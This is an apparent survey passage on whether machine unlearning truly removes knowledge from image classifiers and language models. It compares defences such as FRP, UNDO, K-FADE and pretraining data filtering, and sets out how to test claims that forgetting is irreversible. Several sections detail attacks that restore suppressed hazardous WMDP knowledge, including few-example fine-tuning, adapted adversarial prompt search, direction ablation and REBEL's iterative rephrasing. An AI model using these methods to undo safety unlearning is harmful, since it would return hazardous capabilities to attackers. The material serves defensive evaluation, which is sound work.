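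Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and training on random labels, reduced accuracy on the forget set to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 forgotten pictures. The unlearned models' accuracy on those pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. Since training on the retained pictures didn't teach the retrained model to recognise the forgotten ones, the unlearned models must have kept the information in their weights.

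The result was the same when the forget set's 500 unusual pictures came from all ten classes instead of just aeroplanes, so that a model could not score well just by answering "aeroplane" more often. The retrained model's accuracy stayed very low, and many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%. Fine-tuning on pictures the model had never trained on worked slightly less well than fine-tuning on the original retain set, so some of the recovery depends on repeating familiar data.

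### Distance from the original weights

To explain why some methods resisted better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues compared the weights before unlearning, $\theta_0$, with the weights after it, $\theta_u$. Their first measure is the ordinary distance

$$\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|_2$$

The second, linear mode connectivity, looks at the models on the straight line between the two:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

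Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all along the line between them, and separated by a barrier if it collapses somewhere in between. There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, but not between the original and the model unlearned with SCRUB. In general, methods that moved the weights further gave more resistance to relearning, and distance predicted that resistance more reliably than the presence of a barrier did.

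This suggested some simple defences. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning far better than the earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Distance can't be what makes forgetting last, though. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move the weights very far from their old values, but the network still computes exactly the same function and relearns at the same speed. Distance can only be a useful predictor among the changes that unlearning methods happen to make, and for MRP it is always zero.

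Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested this weakness on language models by adding random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The noise moved the model a distance of 404, almost as far as their own unlearning method did (443), but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retain data then did not raise accuracy, because there was almost nothing to restore. The distance and the relearning gap alone would therefore have made this model look robust.

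Linear mode connectivity didn't help either. On TOFU, none of the 42 models unlearned by ordinary training or by Chen and colleagues' method had a barrier, so the measure could not rank them.

### Which weights the change falls on

Chen and colleagues propose that a robust change should fall on weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text. To find these weights, they run a small sample of each kind of text through the original model. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of a layer's $j$-th input on forget and retain text. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects that input to output $i$, they define

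$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $F$ is large for weights that forget text uses much more than retain text, and $R$ is large for the opposite kind. With $D$ for the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap is

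$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

For example, a layer might have two weights, both equal to 1. If the first input has size 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has size 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text, then $F = (4,\ 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25,\ 4)$. An edit that changes only the first weight has a FRAG of about 0.94, while one that changes both weights equally has a FRAG of zero, however large it is.

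Such an edit should last because the gradient for a weight $W_{ij}$ in a linear layer is proportional to the input $x_j$. If an input is zero on all the text that an attacker trains on, the gradient for every weight attached to it is zero, so fine-tuning can't undo a change to those weights. This is the limiting case of the argument behind MCU, that relearning is slow along directions in which a layer's inputs vary little.

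The protection can fail in several ways. An attacker who trains on forget text makes those inputs active again, as Chen and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers until the inputs respond to other text, or store the knowledge in different weights. The inputs also have to be almost exactly zero, because AdamW, which most of these attacks use, can take nearly full-sized steps on a weight even when its gradient is tiny.

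### How well FRAG predicts relearning

Chen and colleagues tested the predictor under a strong attack by fine-tuning 30 unlearned models on the forget and retain sets together. The models came from applying five unlearning methods to two small Llama models, with three sizes of TOFU forget set. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the relearning gap. A good predictor should have a correlation close to −1, because a higher score should go with a smaller gap.

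| | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Without the 6 models made with Forget-Retain Pruning | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The second row matters because Chen and colleagues designed Forget-Retain Pruning to make the kind of change that FRAG scores highly. Going by these figures, FRAG still predicts well without Forget-Retain Pruning.

However, the correlations in the FRAG column don't match the individual models' scores in the paper's appendix. Recomputing the correlations from those scores gives the same −0.10 for distance without the pruning method, but for FRAG it gives only about −0.60 for all 30 models and −0.30 without the pruning method. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference. Chen and colleagues may have used a different version of the FRAG score for the correlations, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, FRAG's advantage over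 distance is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

The list also shows that most of the correlation comes from the difference between two groups of methods. Methods that delete individual weights or neurons have far higher FRAG scores than methods that adjust all the weights a little, which all score close to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates these two groups much better than it ranks methods within the second one, so it would be little help in choosing between NPO and RMU. But FRAG takes 25 seconds to compute for a model with a billion parameters, compared with about half an hour for the shortest relearning attack in the study.

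### Deleting the weights that forget text uses

Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) turns the same idea into an unlearning method. For each row of an MLP matrix, it ranks the weights three ways and combines the ranks:

$$S_{ij} = \mathrm{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

The method then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of each row. The last term in the score favours large weights, since deleting a tiny weight would change little.

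Chen and colleagues measure forgetting on TOFU by extraction strength, the largest fraction of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the tokens before it. If the model needs the first 18 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.1. Utility combines nine measures of performance on what the model should keep. The attack in the next table is one epoch of training on the forget and retain sets. Selective Pruning, an older method, removes whole neurons.

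| Model and method | Extraction strength: unlearned | Relearned | Utility: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| FRP, stronger setting | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| FRP, milder setting | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | |
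| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.589 |
| FRP, stronger setting | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.499 |
| FRP, milder setting | 0.093 | 0.195 | 0.555 |

FRP came closest to the reference model after the attack, but at the stronger setting its utility was about a third below the reference model's in the smaller Llama and about a quarter below it in the larger one. The milder setting allows a fairer comparison. In the smaller model, FRP then had about the same utility as NPO and Selective Pruning, and relearning recovered less. In the larger model, FRP lost far more utility than NPO even at the milder setting, so a developer would have to decide how much utility to give up for the extra resistance.

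It is worth trying several values of $\beta$ when using FRP, because the main results and the appendix conflict. In the main results, utility rises with $\beta$, as one would expect, since $\beta$ penalizes deleting weights needed for the retain text. The appendix recommends a low $\beta$ to protect utility, and it gives a different value of $\beta$ for the same stronger setting.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, FRP lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 58.3% to 42.9%, and one epoch of fine-tuning on retain data left it at 41.7%. RMU lowered accuracy to 47.9%, but the same fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. FRP again caused a large drop in the model's MMLU score, from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%. FRP's 42.9% accuracy on the cybersecurity questions is also far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could still use much of the knowledge. FRP was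 less stable in Zephyr, where accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.6% after the attack.

Longer attacks show that the deletion mostly delays relearning. The next table gives extraction strength for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning a tenth of TOFU, as the attack on the forget and retain sets continues.

| Method | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
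| FRP | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| NPO | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

The attacker trained on the answers in this test, so even the reference model learned them. But the FRP model learned them much faster, which suggests that the other 97% of its MLP weights, or its untouched attention weights, still held much of the information it needed.

### Flat losses and separate layers of suppression

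Two other approaches change how the weights suppress knowledge rather than which weights move. Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to make forgetting survive small changes to the weights. During training, it looks for the small change $\delta$ that would undo the most forgetting and minimises the loss with that change included:

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}_f(\theta + \delta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\right]$$

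$\mathcal{L}_f$ is an unlearning loss such as NPO's, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The result is a flat region of the loss, where an attacker's first steps have little effect.

The obvious weakness is that fine-tuning can move the weights out of this region. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of 40 and then 500 steps on sharpness-aware models that had unlearned either Korean or arithmetic. The forgetting weakened considerably under the stronger attacks. Similarly, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that on news articles, sharpness-aware training gave NPO almost no additional protection against relearning.

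*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* starts from a guess about why relearning one part of a forget set brings back the rest. Standard unlearning may create a single mechanism that suppresses the whole set, so fine-tuning on any part of it switches the mechanism off for everything. Layered Unlearning tries to create several mechanisms instead. With three parts A, B and C, the developer proceeds as follows:

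1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

Every stage also protects the ordinary retain set. The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C. If an attacker later relearns B, the mechanism specific to A should stay in place.

In a toy classification task with two parts, A and B, Layered Unlearning worked in one direction only. After standard unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After Layered Unlearning, it raised accuracy on A only to 30%, but relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Zephyr models unlearned with a layered version of RMU showed the same asymmetry. It therefore makes sense to put the most sensitive material in the first part and text that an attacker could easily find in the last.

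The layered models were also more vulnerable to fine-tuning on ordinary text than to fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. When the attacker trained on later parts, switching from questions to text raised recovered accuracy on earlier parts by ten points on average. A test that used only questions would have overstated the benefit of Layered Unlearning. If the explanation is right, the method also leaves the knowledge in the weights by design, because it works by adding more mechanisms to suppress that knowledge.

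### Copying the behaviour into new weights

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows most directly why good behaviour isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

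The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model when both were fine-tuned on it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same reference outputs, relearned about as slowly as the reference model. The bilingual model and the third model had both been trained to imitate the reference model and had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what was in their weights before that training. An arithmetic task, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

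This suggests that a developer can first unlearn with any standard technique, then use distillation to train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns only what the unlearned model still expresses in its outputs, so it doesn't receive the knowledge suppressed in the old weights. In some experiments, the new models relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the first step worked. RMU, which had the least favourable balance between forgetting and retaining arithmetic, also gave the least robust copies.

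Distilling a model with an inserted projection could likewise produce a copy with ordinary weights and no projection to remove. But the copy could also learn any supposedly unlearned knowledge that still appears in the projected model's outputs, for instance in free-form answers.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta_u$ instead of discarding them, then repairs the damaged model by distillation:

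$$\theta_{start} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is erased, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. Nothing changes when $\alpha = 0$, and the student is a completely new model when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. This resembles the noise defence for image classifiers, except that the repair step imitates the unlearned model's outputs.

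More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took more compute to repair. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while the arithmetic task needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, because the teacher's outputs replace labels during distillation.

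The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter before the repair. Relearning on WMDP became harder, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and other robust methods had similar trade-offs. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training corpus, so a developer with more data and computing might lose less. However, even 60% of the original training cost could be unaffordable for a very large model.

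### Reapplying the change after fine-tuning

For a company that keeps its weights private, repeating the unlearning after each fine-tuning run takes less compute than distillation. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents K-FADE, a method whose changes are suited to being reapplied in this way.

K-FADE looks for the change to the weights that increases the forget loss most for a given effect on the retain set. For a small change $\delta$, the average shift in the model's output probabilities on retain text, measured by KL divergence, is about

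$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

where the matrix $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, describes how sensitive those outputs are to the weights. With $\mathcal{L}_F$ for a loss that rises as the forget text becomes less probable, the best direction is

$$\delta \propto G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F$$

Suppose a model has two weights, each with a forget gradient of 1. Retain outputs are a hundred times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so $G$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Plain gradient ascent would move both weights by 1, while the Gauss-Newton step moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. To first order, the Gauss-Newton step produces about half as much forgetting, but it changes the retain outputs only a hundredth as much.

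For a real language model, $G$ would have a row and a column for every weight, so the method uses a compact approximation called K-FAC. On WMDP and TOFU, K-FADE suppressed the forget data while changing the model's other outputs less than earlier methods did. McKinney and colleagues give no formal guarantee of deletion. They report that fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the unlearning, so preserving behavior on the retain set is evidently not enough to make a change permanent.

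The change often worked again, however, when they added it to the fine-tuned model. If $\theta_{ft}$ stands for the weights after a customer's fine-tuning, the provider serves

$$\theta_{ft} + (\theta_u - \theta_0)$$

and doesn't have to compute a new unlearning step. Changes saved from other methods transferred less well. "Often" isn't always, so a provider would need to test each customer's model before serving it.

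### Knowledge the model never learned

The surest way to keep knowledge out of the weights is to remove it from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them.

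Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers and similar texts in the WMDP forget corpus. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those likely to contain hazardous knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and rejects every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents used for the main part of training.

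The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge and performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training could resist. According to their survey of earlier work, fine-tuning could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred steps. The attack text was about 0.05% as large as the training data, so a filtered model could presumably learn the material from a longer attack. But the attack would have to teach the material from scratch, apart from related knowledge that the filter had let through.

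This result sets a standard for methods that edit a finished model, but filtering can't replace them. Filtering requires a new training run, so it can't be used to meet a deletion request that arrives after release. The developer also has to know in advance what the model shouldn't learn. O'Brien and colleagues tested models of modest ability, training them only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge from what it did learn.

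A filtered model can also still use hazardous information in its prompt, for instance from a search tool. Circuit Breakers helped against this, so changing the model's internal representations is a useful addition to filtering its training data. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

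## How to test a claim that forgetting is irreversible

Researchers have attacked these defences with anything from three passes over ten examples to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, so a defence that looks stronger than another may only have faced a weaker attack. To make results comparable, a tester has to settle several things before training anything, beginning with what the developer claims.

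### Write down the claim and the attacker's access

No test can refute the claim that forgetting is irreversible unless the claim specifies who is attacking and with what. A company that sells fine-tuning could make the testable claim that, while the projection stays fixed, no run of up to 2,000 steps on data that passes its filter will raise accuracy on the forgotten facts more than five points above that of a reference model given the same training. A developer who publishes the weights can't assume a fixed projection or filtered data, and would struggle to justify the 2,000-step limit.

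Deeb and Roger recommend that developers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach. If the method is meant to make information harder to reach, the tester measures how hard it is to recover. If the method is meant to remove information, one successful attack refutes the claim, as long as the attack did not supply the facts itself. Łucki, Wei and colleagues apply the stricter standard, removal, to hazardous knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They count unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that contains little or no information about the target.

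Measurements that need no attack, such as the PCA and CKA comparisons by Xu and colleagues, can help a tester decide which models to attack first, but they can't replace the attack.

### Split the facts so that some cannot teach the others

Deeb and Roger call their attack, described earlier, retraining on T. The tester divides the forgotten facts at random into two parts, T and V, fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and measures its accuracy on V. If nobody could infer the facts in V from those in T, any accuracy on V beyond guessing must come from the model's weights. An unlearning method $U$ is then only as good as its result under the strongest attack:

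$$\max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The average is over different random splits. The attack works on models that have learned to suppress a certain kind of fact in general, because training on T also undoes the suppression for V.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets for the test:

- Years is the set of twentieth-century dates that Xiao and colleagues also used.
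- WMDP-Deduped leaves out WMDP questions that test skills or that rely on the same piece of information as another question.
- Their version of MMLU sorts the exam's subjects into ten groups with little overlap. Four groups form T, one forms V, and the other five serve as the retain set.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

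Each set has 157 questions in V and 628 in T. With Random Birthdays, the researchers could check directly whether T reveals the answers to the questions in V. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%.

They then had Llama-3-8B unlearn the facts by three methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in either format. They considered only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack was, as mentioned earlier, at least 88% of the original model's after the same attack. Even when they increased the strength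 of RMU on Years until retain accuracy fell to 25%, the attack restored much of the accuracy on V.

This result dates from 2024 and covers the methods of that time, so it doesn't show how MRP or MCU would perform. The ratio also stays above zero when a model is only guessing. If the original model scored 70% after the attack, a model that guessed among four options would score about 25%, giving a ratio of 36%.

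On Random Birthdays, the ratio was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. If the original model answered nearly all these questions correctly, 35% is close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a recent fine-tuning run is more superficial and therefore easier to remove. The same concern applies to much of the literature, because experimenters also teach models the TOFU facts by fine-tuning. Invented facts make it practical to train a reference model without them, but it is better to test on pretraining knowledge as well, because a defence may look stronger on invented facts than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

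The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on the facts in T might not recover those in V. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model that had to hide facts one by one. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them, while keeping others, by training only the second half. The knowledge was therefore still in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% on the others, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%. They caution that this result may not apply to knowledge that a model hides in more natural ways.

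Skills are harder to test than facts because practicing one part of a skill, such as programming, usually improves the rest. For skills, the tester has to rely on the comparison with a reference model.

The number of questions limits how small a difference the test can detect. For ordinary right-or-wrong scoring of $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}}$$

This comes to 5.5 percentage points with two runs on different sets of 157 questions, and it would be 15 points with the roughly 41 cybersecurity questions that Xiao and colleagues hold out. Their scoring uses probabilities and probably varies less, but supporting a claim of a five-point difference still requires several hundred questions or many repeated splits.

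### Attack with several kinds of data

The tester should run the same attack separately with part of the forget set, related text that doesn't contain the answers, retain text and unrelated text, because each corresponds to a different attacker. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of a novel can buy a copy, while a customer who fine-tunes the model for bookkeeping may undo the unlearning by accident.

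The result of a relearning test can depend greatly on the training data. Chen and colleagues attacked each of their TOFU models with the retain set, the forget set and both together, for one epoch each time. RMU had lowered the extraction strength of Llama-3.2-3B to 0.054. Training on the retain set raised it to 0.123 and training on the forget set raised it to 0.139, but training on both raised it to 0.755. Testing with either set alone would have made RMU look fairly robust.

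Part of the difference could come from training length, because an epoch on a larger dataset takes more steps. The attack on the forget set alone took only about 50 steps. To separate the effect of the data from that of training length, a tester should compare the attacks at equal numbers of steps as well as epochs.

Fine-tuning on very little data can undo unlearning. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and released, using ten examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. The same ten examples raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO from 29.5% to 52.7%. With 1,000 examples, accuracy recovered fully for both methods. The retain set includes general biology, so although Łucki and colleagues call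 such examples unrelated, this doesn't show that text from any field would work as well.

### Search for the strongest attack

A defence has to hold against the best attack within the budget, and one training run with default settings is unlikely to be that attack. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, doubling from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032. They measured accuracy after each of six epochs and kept the highest value. They also compared several ways of computing the attacker's loss and found that training on the question, the letter and the answer together recovered the most.

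The search should include both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger point to Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence designed to withstand fine-tuning that remained vulnerable to parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. Studies also differ in their choice of optimiser, with Deeb and Roger using Lion and Chen and colleagues using AdamW.

A reasonable starting grid combines four kinds of data, four learning rates and two methods, LoRA and full fine-tuning, which makes 32 runs. Measuring accuracy after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps lets each run cover five attack lengths. The tester should then repeat the most successful settings with a much longer run, other optimisers and several random seeds.

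Taking the best of many results tends to inflate the score, because some results will be high by luck. This may be why the model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% on V, rather than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The tester can correct for luck by choosing the settings on one set of held-out questions and reporting the result on another, or by running the same search on the reference model.

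### Let the tester change the defence

An attack can fail because it was built for a different kind of model. RMU looked robust in early evaluations because it disrupts the gradients that a standard search for adversarial prompts relies on. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to account for this and tried several other ways of recovering knowledge. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

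| Test | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Reading an answer from each layer with the model's output matrix (best layer) | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Adapted search for adversarial prompts | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget examples | 62.4% | 47.4% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% |

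The last test requires no training. The tester calculates the average difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states at each layer, then projects it out while the unlearned model runs. This fully restored the original accuracy for RMU. The weight deletion involved only 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model and 2.0% in the NPO model, so a small part of each network was suppressing a good deal of knowledge.

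Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on a model they had trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. Fine-tuning on five examples raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 57.3%, and removing the directions raised it to 50.7%. By these measures, RMU was easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

If a method inserts a module, the tester must be allowed to change or remove it. For MRP, the tester should run every attack in at least three versions: one with $Q$ fixed, one that trains $Q$ along with the other weights, and one without the projection. If the claim is about published weights, the tester should run the version without the projection first, because deleting the hook may refute the claim before any training. If the developer has folded the projection into the weights, the tester should let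 fine-tuning change the folded matrices freely.

### Give a reference model the same attack

The reference model needs the same data, the same search over settings and the same tests as the unlearned model. Otherwise, a longer search for one model could produce a difference by itself. The tester should also attack the original model, because fine-tuning on the right question format can raise its accuracy too.

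If retraining is too expensive and a small model with invented facts isn't a good enough substitute, the tester can add to V invented multiple-choice questions in the same format, whose answers no model could know. If accuracy on these also rises during the attack, the model is getting better at guessing, for example by choosing the longest option. This control doesn't show how quickly a model would learn the real facts from related text, so it can't fully replace a reference model.

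### Read the knowledge out in several ways

Multiple-choice questions are quick to score, and a tester can read the probabilities of the four letters even when the model refuses to answer. But a model's multiple-choice score can be higher or lower than its written answers would suggest. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial prompts that restored much of the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy but not always its ability to hold a conversation. Other prompts made its replies fluent again, but those replies were often wrong and overconfident. A test therefore also needs written answers, which a person or another model grades for correctness.

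One free answer per question is not enough, because a model usually samples its words at random. If it reveals a fact with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that leaks a fact once in 200 attempts on average will usually look safe in a single attempt, but the chance of at least one leak is 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000.

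*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adapting the questions. One language model rewrites a question many times, another grades how much of the forgotten answer each reply reveals, and the most revealing versions become the starting point for the next round. The test models were small Llama models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU. After unlearning with SimNPO, 2% of the facts leaked in response to the standard questions, 45% with 1,000 sampled answers per question, and 60% with REBEL. For RMU, the figures were 0.25%, 1.75% and 16.5%, so repeated sampling alone would have missed most of the leakage that REBEL found.

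The model that rewrites the questions is given the correct answer, so its prompts may reveal part of it. Running the same search on a reference model would show how many leaks come from the prompts. This control matters even more for multiple-choice questions, where REBEL's success rate on WMDP biology reached 93% for one unlearning method. Ten independent guesses at a four-option question include the correct letter 94% of the time, so finding one successful prompt among thousands is weak evidence of knowledge.

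Rybak and colleagues also report that the results of relearning attacks poorly predict how much knowledge their prompts recover. A model that relearns slowly can still reveal that knowledge when prompted, so a tester has to run both kinds of attack.

The last test is whether a linear probe can still detect the forgotten information in the hidden states. In one experiment from *Erased, but Not Gone*, image classifiers had unlearned one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 by four different methods. Their accuracy on the forgotten class was nearly zero, but linear probes identified it in 70% to 83% of cases. The tester should train the same probe on a reference model here too, because features learned from the other nine classes may be good enough to recognise the tenth.

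### Score the recovery

The same results can look quite different depending on the formula. Let $A_0$ be the original model's accuracy, $A_u$ the accuracy after unlearning and $A_r$ the accuracy after relearning. One natural score is the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restored. Another is the share of the original margin over chance that the attacked model has, where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing:

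$$\frac{A_r-A_u}{A_0-A_u} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{A_r-c}{A_0-c}$$

The table shows both for the cybersecurity results of Xiao and colleagues, where $A_0$ is 57.6%. The last column divides $A_r$ by $A_0$. Deeb and Roger's ratio is similar but divides by the original model's accuracy after the attack.

| Method | Unlearned | Relearned | Lost accuracy regained | Margin over chance | Relearned divided by original |
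|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% | 37% | 65% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 20% | 55% |

Before subtracting 25%, the tester has to check that a model without the knowledge would score that. Xiao and colleagues use four-option questions, but they measure accuracy as the average probability the model gives the correct option, not as a count of correct answers. Chance is still 25%, because a model without the knowledge scores exactly 25% if it divides its probability evenly and 25% on average if it guesses confidently.

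The two scores differ because CIR alone pushed accuracy below chance (25%). The attack raised it by 17 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%, but the first 4.8 points just brought the model back to guessing. Only the share of lost accuracy includes those points as recovered knowledge. With MCU added, the model started at 25.9%, so the margin over chance includes 0.9 points of knowledge that the attacker ends up with but the attack didn't restore. For MLP Breaking alone, the choice of score makes little difference because the attack restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

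The ranking is the same under both measures, but the apparent benefit of MCU differs. The attack is two and a half times as successful without MCU as with it when measured by the share of lost accuracy recovered, but less than twice as successful when measured by the margin over chance. The margin over chance is the better summary because it measures what the attacker can use and doesn't depend on how far below chance the unlearned model started.

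A reference model would give a better floor than 25%. If it reached 30% after the same attack, using that figure in place of $c$ would make the three scores 93%, 26% and 6%. Raising the floor by five points hardly affects the score for the weakest defence, but it removes most of what the attack seemed to recover from the strongest one. An accurate floor therefore matters more for stronger defences.

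A single score can't show whether recovery had stopped when the test ended, so the tester should publish accuracy at every measured step for the unlearned, reference and original models. The tester should also publish their utility before the attack and at each of these steps, because fine-tuning repairs general damage along with specific knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent had lowered the utility of Llama-3.2-1B to 0.199. One epoch of fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 0.598, about the same as the reference model's, while extraction strength rose from 0.086 to 0.284.

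### When a model only looks robust

An attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with successful forgetting, and most of them leave signs in the results:

- If the attack was too short, accuracy is still rising at the last measurement. Forget-Retain Pruning came close to the reference model after one epoch but was far from it after ten.
- If the learning rate was too low, the model hardly learns even the facts in T. If it was too high, utility falls or the loss swings wildly. Accuracy on V means little until the model has learned T.
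- If unlearning ruined the model, utility is low before the attack and the model also learns T more slowly than the reference model does. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example. When they deleted the largest 3% of the MLP weights, extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after an epoch of training on the retain set, which looks like perfect resistance. But utility was zero before the attack and only 0.013 after it.
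- If the attack data were too distant from the forgotten facts, the model learns the data well but accuracy on V stays flat. Adding a small part of the forget set then makes it jump, while the reference model's accuracy on V hardly moves.
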